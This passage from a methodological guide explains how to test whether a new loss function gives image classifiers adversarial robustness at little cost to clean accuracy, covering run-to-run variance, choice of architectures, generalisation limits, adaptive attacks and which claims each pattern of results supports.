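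The 0.2-point standard error already includes that luck, so researchers need to add only the variation in true accuracy:

√(0.2² + 0.033² + 0.033²) ≈ 0.205 points

Adding 0.15 for each network instead would count the same luck twice and give 0.29.

Jordan also found that the networks' errors on different images were nearly independent. Together with the measured variation, this suggests that two networks trained with the same recipe would disagree on about 420 of the 10,000 images. Most of the 400 disagreements between the standard model and the new one could therefore come from random differences in training rather than from the loss.

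Averaging over several runs reduces this noise. If both methods tend to fail on the same images, ten runs of each lower the standard error from 0.2 to about 0.07 points, and a loss that does not reduce clean accuracy would almost always pass the 0.5-point test on all five architectures. If the methods consistently fail on different images, part of the error remains, and only more test images can reduce it. Researchers can account for both sources of error by resampling the images and the runs when they calculate the interval.

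A new loss may be less stable than cross-entropy. If the true accuracy of networks trained with it varies by 0.5 points between runs, the standard error for one pair of networks rises to 0.54 points. Ten runs of each reduce it to about 0.17 points, just small enough for the test to be useful. Krishnamachari treats ten runs as a practical minimum and thirty as comfortable.

Repeating training with different starting weights leaves out the variation from tuning. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the choice of tuning run affected results about as much as the starting weights did. Runs that share one set of tuned settings also share any luck in finding them. If one run's result has variance V and the results have correlation ρ, the average of k runs has variance

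V/k + (k − 1)ρV/k

With ρ = 0.2, ten runs give about as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and adding more runs can never raise that number above five. Repeating the tuning a few times can therefore help more than adding seeds. When that takes too much compute, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many other sources of randomness as possible, including the choice of training and test images. In their simulations, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and reported an improvement in about 10% of cases where none existed.

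Robust accuracy may vary much more between training runs than clean accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points in certified robustness across ten seeds, compared with 0.1 points for ordinary ImageNet accuracy in an earlier study. Certified robustness depends on the proof method as well as the network, so accuracy under attack may vary less. But two of Habibi and colleagues' runs differed widely in accuracy under attack, despite apparently identical settings. A paper should report the robust accuracy of every run, and the lowest figure matters most to anyone who plans to train the model only once.

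### Which architectures to test

The architectures should differ in ways that could affect the loss. They should have different activation functions, since the gradient penalty failed with ReLUs. They should also use different kinds of normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Batch normalisation uses averages over many images, while layer normalisation treats each image separately. The set should include both convolution and attention, and networks of different sizes.

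If every transformer in the test has smooth activations and every convolutional network has ReLUs, researchers can't tell whether the architecture or the activation function caused a failure. The following set of models avoids this problem fairly well.

| Network | Main operation | Activation | Normalisation | Weights | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolution | ReLU | Batch | 11 million | Development |
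| ResNet-18, modified | Convolution | GeLU | Batch | 11 million | Development |
| DeiT-S | Attention | GeLU | Layer | 22 million | Development |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Convolution | ReLU | Batch | 36 million | Held back |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | GeLU | Layer | 28 million | Held back |

The two ResNet-18s differ only in activation. WideResNet-28-10 differs from the ordinary ResNet-18 mainly in size, and ConvNeXt-T differs from DeiT-S mainly in using convolution instead of attention. Normalisation is harder to isolate, because ConvNeXt-T also differs from the modified ResNet-18 in size and layout.

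Five networks are too few to show how all four features interact, because two options for each feature give 16 combinations. For example, a loss might fail only when a network has both ReLUs and layer normalisation, and no network in the table has both.

Researchers would develop the loss on three of the networks and hold back the other two until the loss's own settings, such as the weight of a penalty, are final. On the held-back networks, they may still tune ordinary settings such as the learning rate, with the same number of trials for each method, but the loss's own settings should stay fixed or follow a rule written down in advance. For Claim B, the same list of strengths applies to every network. If the loss works on a held-back network only after researchers adjust its own settings, it may still be useful, but it is not a drop-in replacement for cross-entropy.

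Researchers should report every architecture separately. Suppose the clean-accuracy costs on five networks are 0.1, 0.0, −0.2, 0.1 and 2.4 points, and the robust accuracies are 52%, 49%, 51%, 48% and 2%. The average cost is 0.48 points and the average robust accuracy is 40.4%, so both averages satisfy Claim A even though the loss failed on the fifth network. Researchers should also report each type of attack separately. Talluri found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when he tested leading CIFAR-10 models under several kinds of perturbation budget.

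Requiring every network to pass also protects against false positives. A loss whose true drop in clean accuracy equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing on any one network, but about a 12% chance of passing on at least one of five if the results are independent.

### How far five architectures generalise

Ten runs on each of five architectures produce 50 networks, but they test only five architectures. Treating related measurements as independent is an error that Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication. More seeds make the result for ResNet-18 more precise but provide no evidence about other architectures.

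If researchers drew five architectures at random from a large population and the loss succeeded on all five, they could say with 95% confidence only that it works on at least 55% of that population. For n successes out of n, this lower bound is 0.05^(1/n). Showing that the loss works on at least 90% would take 29 architectures without a failure.

Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, separate the factors a study holds fixed from those it samples at random, and a study's conclusion generalises only over the random ones. They then ask how likely two independent studies of the same size are to give similar results.

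Suppose a new loss beats adversarial training on 80% of architectures, and two laboratories each test five chosen at random. There is a 78% chance that their numbers of wins differ by at most one. Otherwise, one laboratory might report five wins and the other three. Each laboratory would need to test about 25 architectures for their success rates to agree within 20 percentage points 95% of the time. Matteucci and Neumann's method can estimate the number of architectures needed from a small preliminary study.

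Both calculations assume random sampling, but researchers usually choose well-known networks, and there is no agreed list of all architectures to sample from. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) accepts that any tested set will cover only a tiny fraction of possible designs. It argues that generalising beyond that set requires understanding why a result holds and which properties of the networks cause it.

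An explanation of why a loss works or fails can make a small test more informative. If the explanation for why gradient penalties fail with ReLUs is right, the penalties should work on other networks with smooth activations, and researchers can test this on a held-back network. Without an explanation, success on five architectures supports using the loss on similar networks and trying it on others, but it doesn't support a claim about neural networks in general.

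### Attacks, datasets and independent re-testing

A strong attack on one architecture does not validate results on another, because the same loss may mask gradients in one network and not in the next. AutoAttack is therefore only the minimum for each architecture. Researchers also need adaptive attacks that

- work directly on the logits, aim at every wrong class in turn and average over any randomness;
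- try harmful changes found on networks trained with other strengths of the same loss, which the frontier sweep has already produced;
- try harmful changes found on the other architectures.

An image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The adversarially trained networks must be attacked with equal effort, since a weaker attack on either side would distort the frontiers. Faster screening methods can't yet replace these attacks. Talluri describes one that is about 30 times faster than a standard attack, but its developers validated it only on convolutional networks.

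People who did not design the loss should repeat the attacks, since even defense designers who tried adaptive attacks missed the weaknesses that Tramèr and colleagues found. The loss's designers can help by publishing the trained weights, the training code and the altered images. A second group should also retrain at least one network from scratch, because attacking the published weights can't show whether most training runs fail.

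*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a replication study in a different field, recommends checking whether an improvement comes from the proposed method. For a new loss, this means training with and without it while keeping everything else the same.

The study also treats success on varied datasets as evidence that a method will generalise. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet would be a reasonable pair because they differ in image size, number of classes and typical budget. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images make the clean-accuracy test more precise. If exactly one of two models is correct on 4,000 of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.13 points.

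CIFAR-100 is harder to use. If two models disagree on 1,500 of its 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.39 points, so a single pair of models can't pass a 0.5-point test even if they are equally accurate. Ten runs of each method could reduce the error to about 0.12 points. Each dataset also needs its own minimum robust accuracy. For ImageNet at 4/255, 30% would be comparable to the 40% for CIFAR-10, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested reached 34.96%.

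### What each pattern of results would support

The table applies when researchers have fixed the margin, budgets and minimum robust accuracy in advance. Except where noted, the robust accuracies are those that remain after adaptive attacks and independent re-testing.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Cost below 0.5 points and robust accuracy above the minimum on every architecture and dataset | A, for similar architectures and data. Also B, wherever adversarial training has a higher cost at the same robust accuracy |
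| The same, but only on some architectures | A for those architectures only |
| The same, but only after new settings for each held-back architecture | A for a loss that needs retuning, not for a drop-in replacement |
| Cost above 0.5 points, with a frontier above that of adversarial training throughout the chosen range | B |
| Frontiers that cross | B only at the levels of robustness where the new loss is ahead |
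| Cost below 0.5 points, a clear gain in robustness at 1/255 and robust accuracy below the minimum at 8/255 | C. Also B at low robustness, if the loss beats adversarial training with very small budgets |
| More clean accuracy but less robust accuracy than a single adversarially trained model | None until researchers compare the frontiers |
| No significant difference in clean accuracy, with an interval that extends above 0.5 points | Neither A nor C until there are more runs or test images |
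| Adversarial training shows no clean-accuracy cost in the same experiment | Neither A nor B, because the baseline or task can't reveal the trade-off |
| High robust accuracy under AutoAttack that disappears under an adaptive attack | None |
| A cost interval entirely above 0.5 points on one architecture | Evidence against A and C as general claims, though B remains possible |
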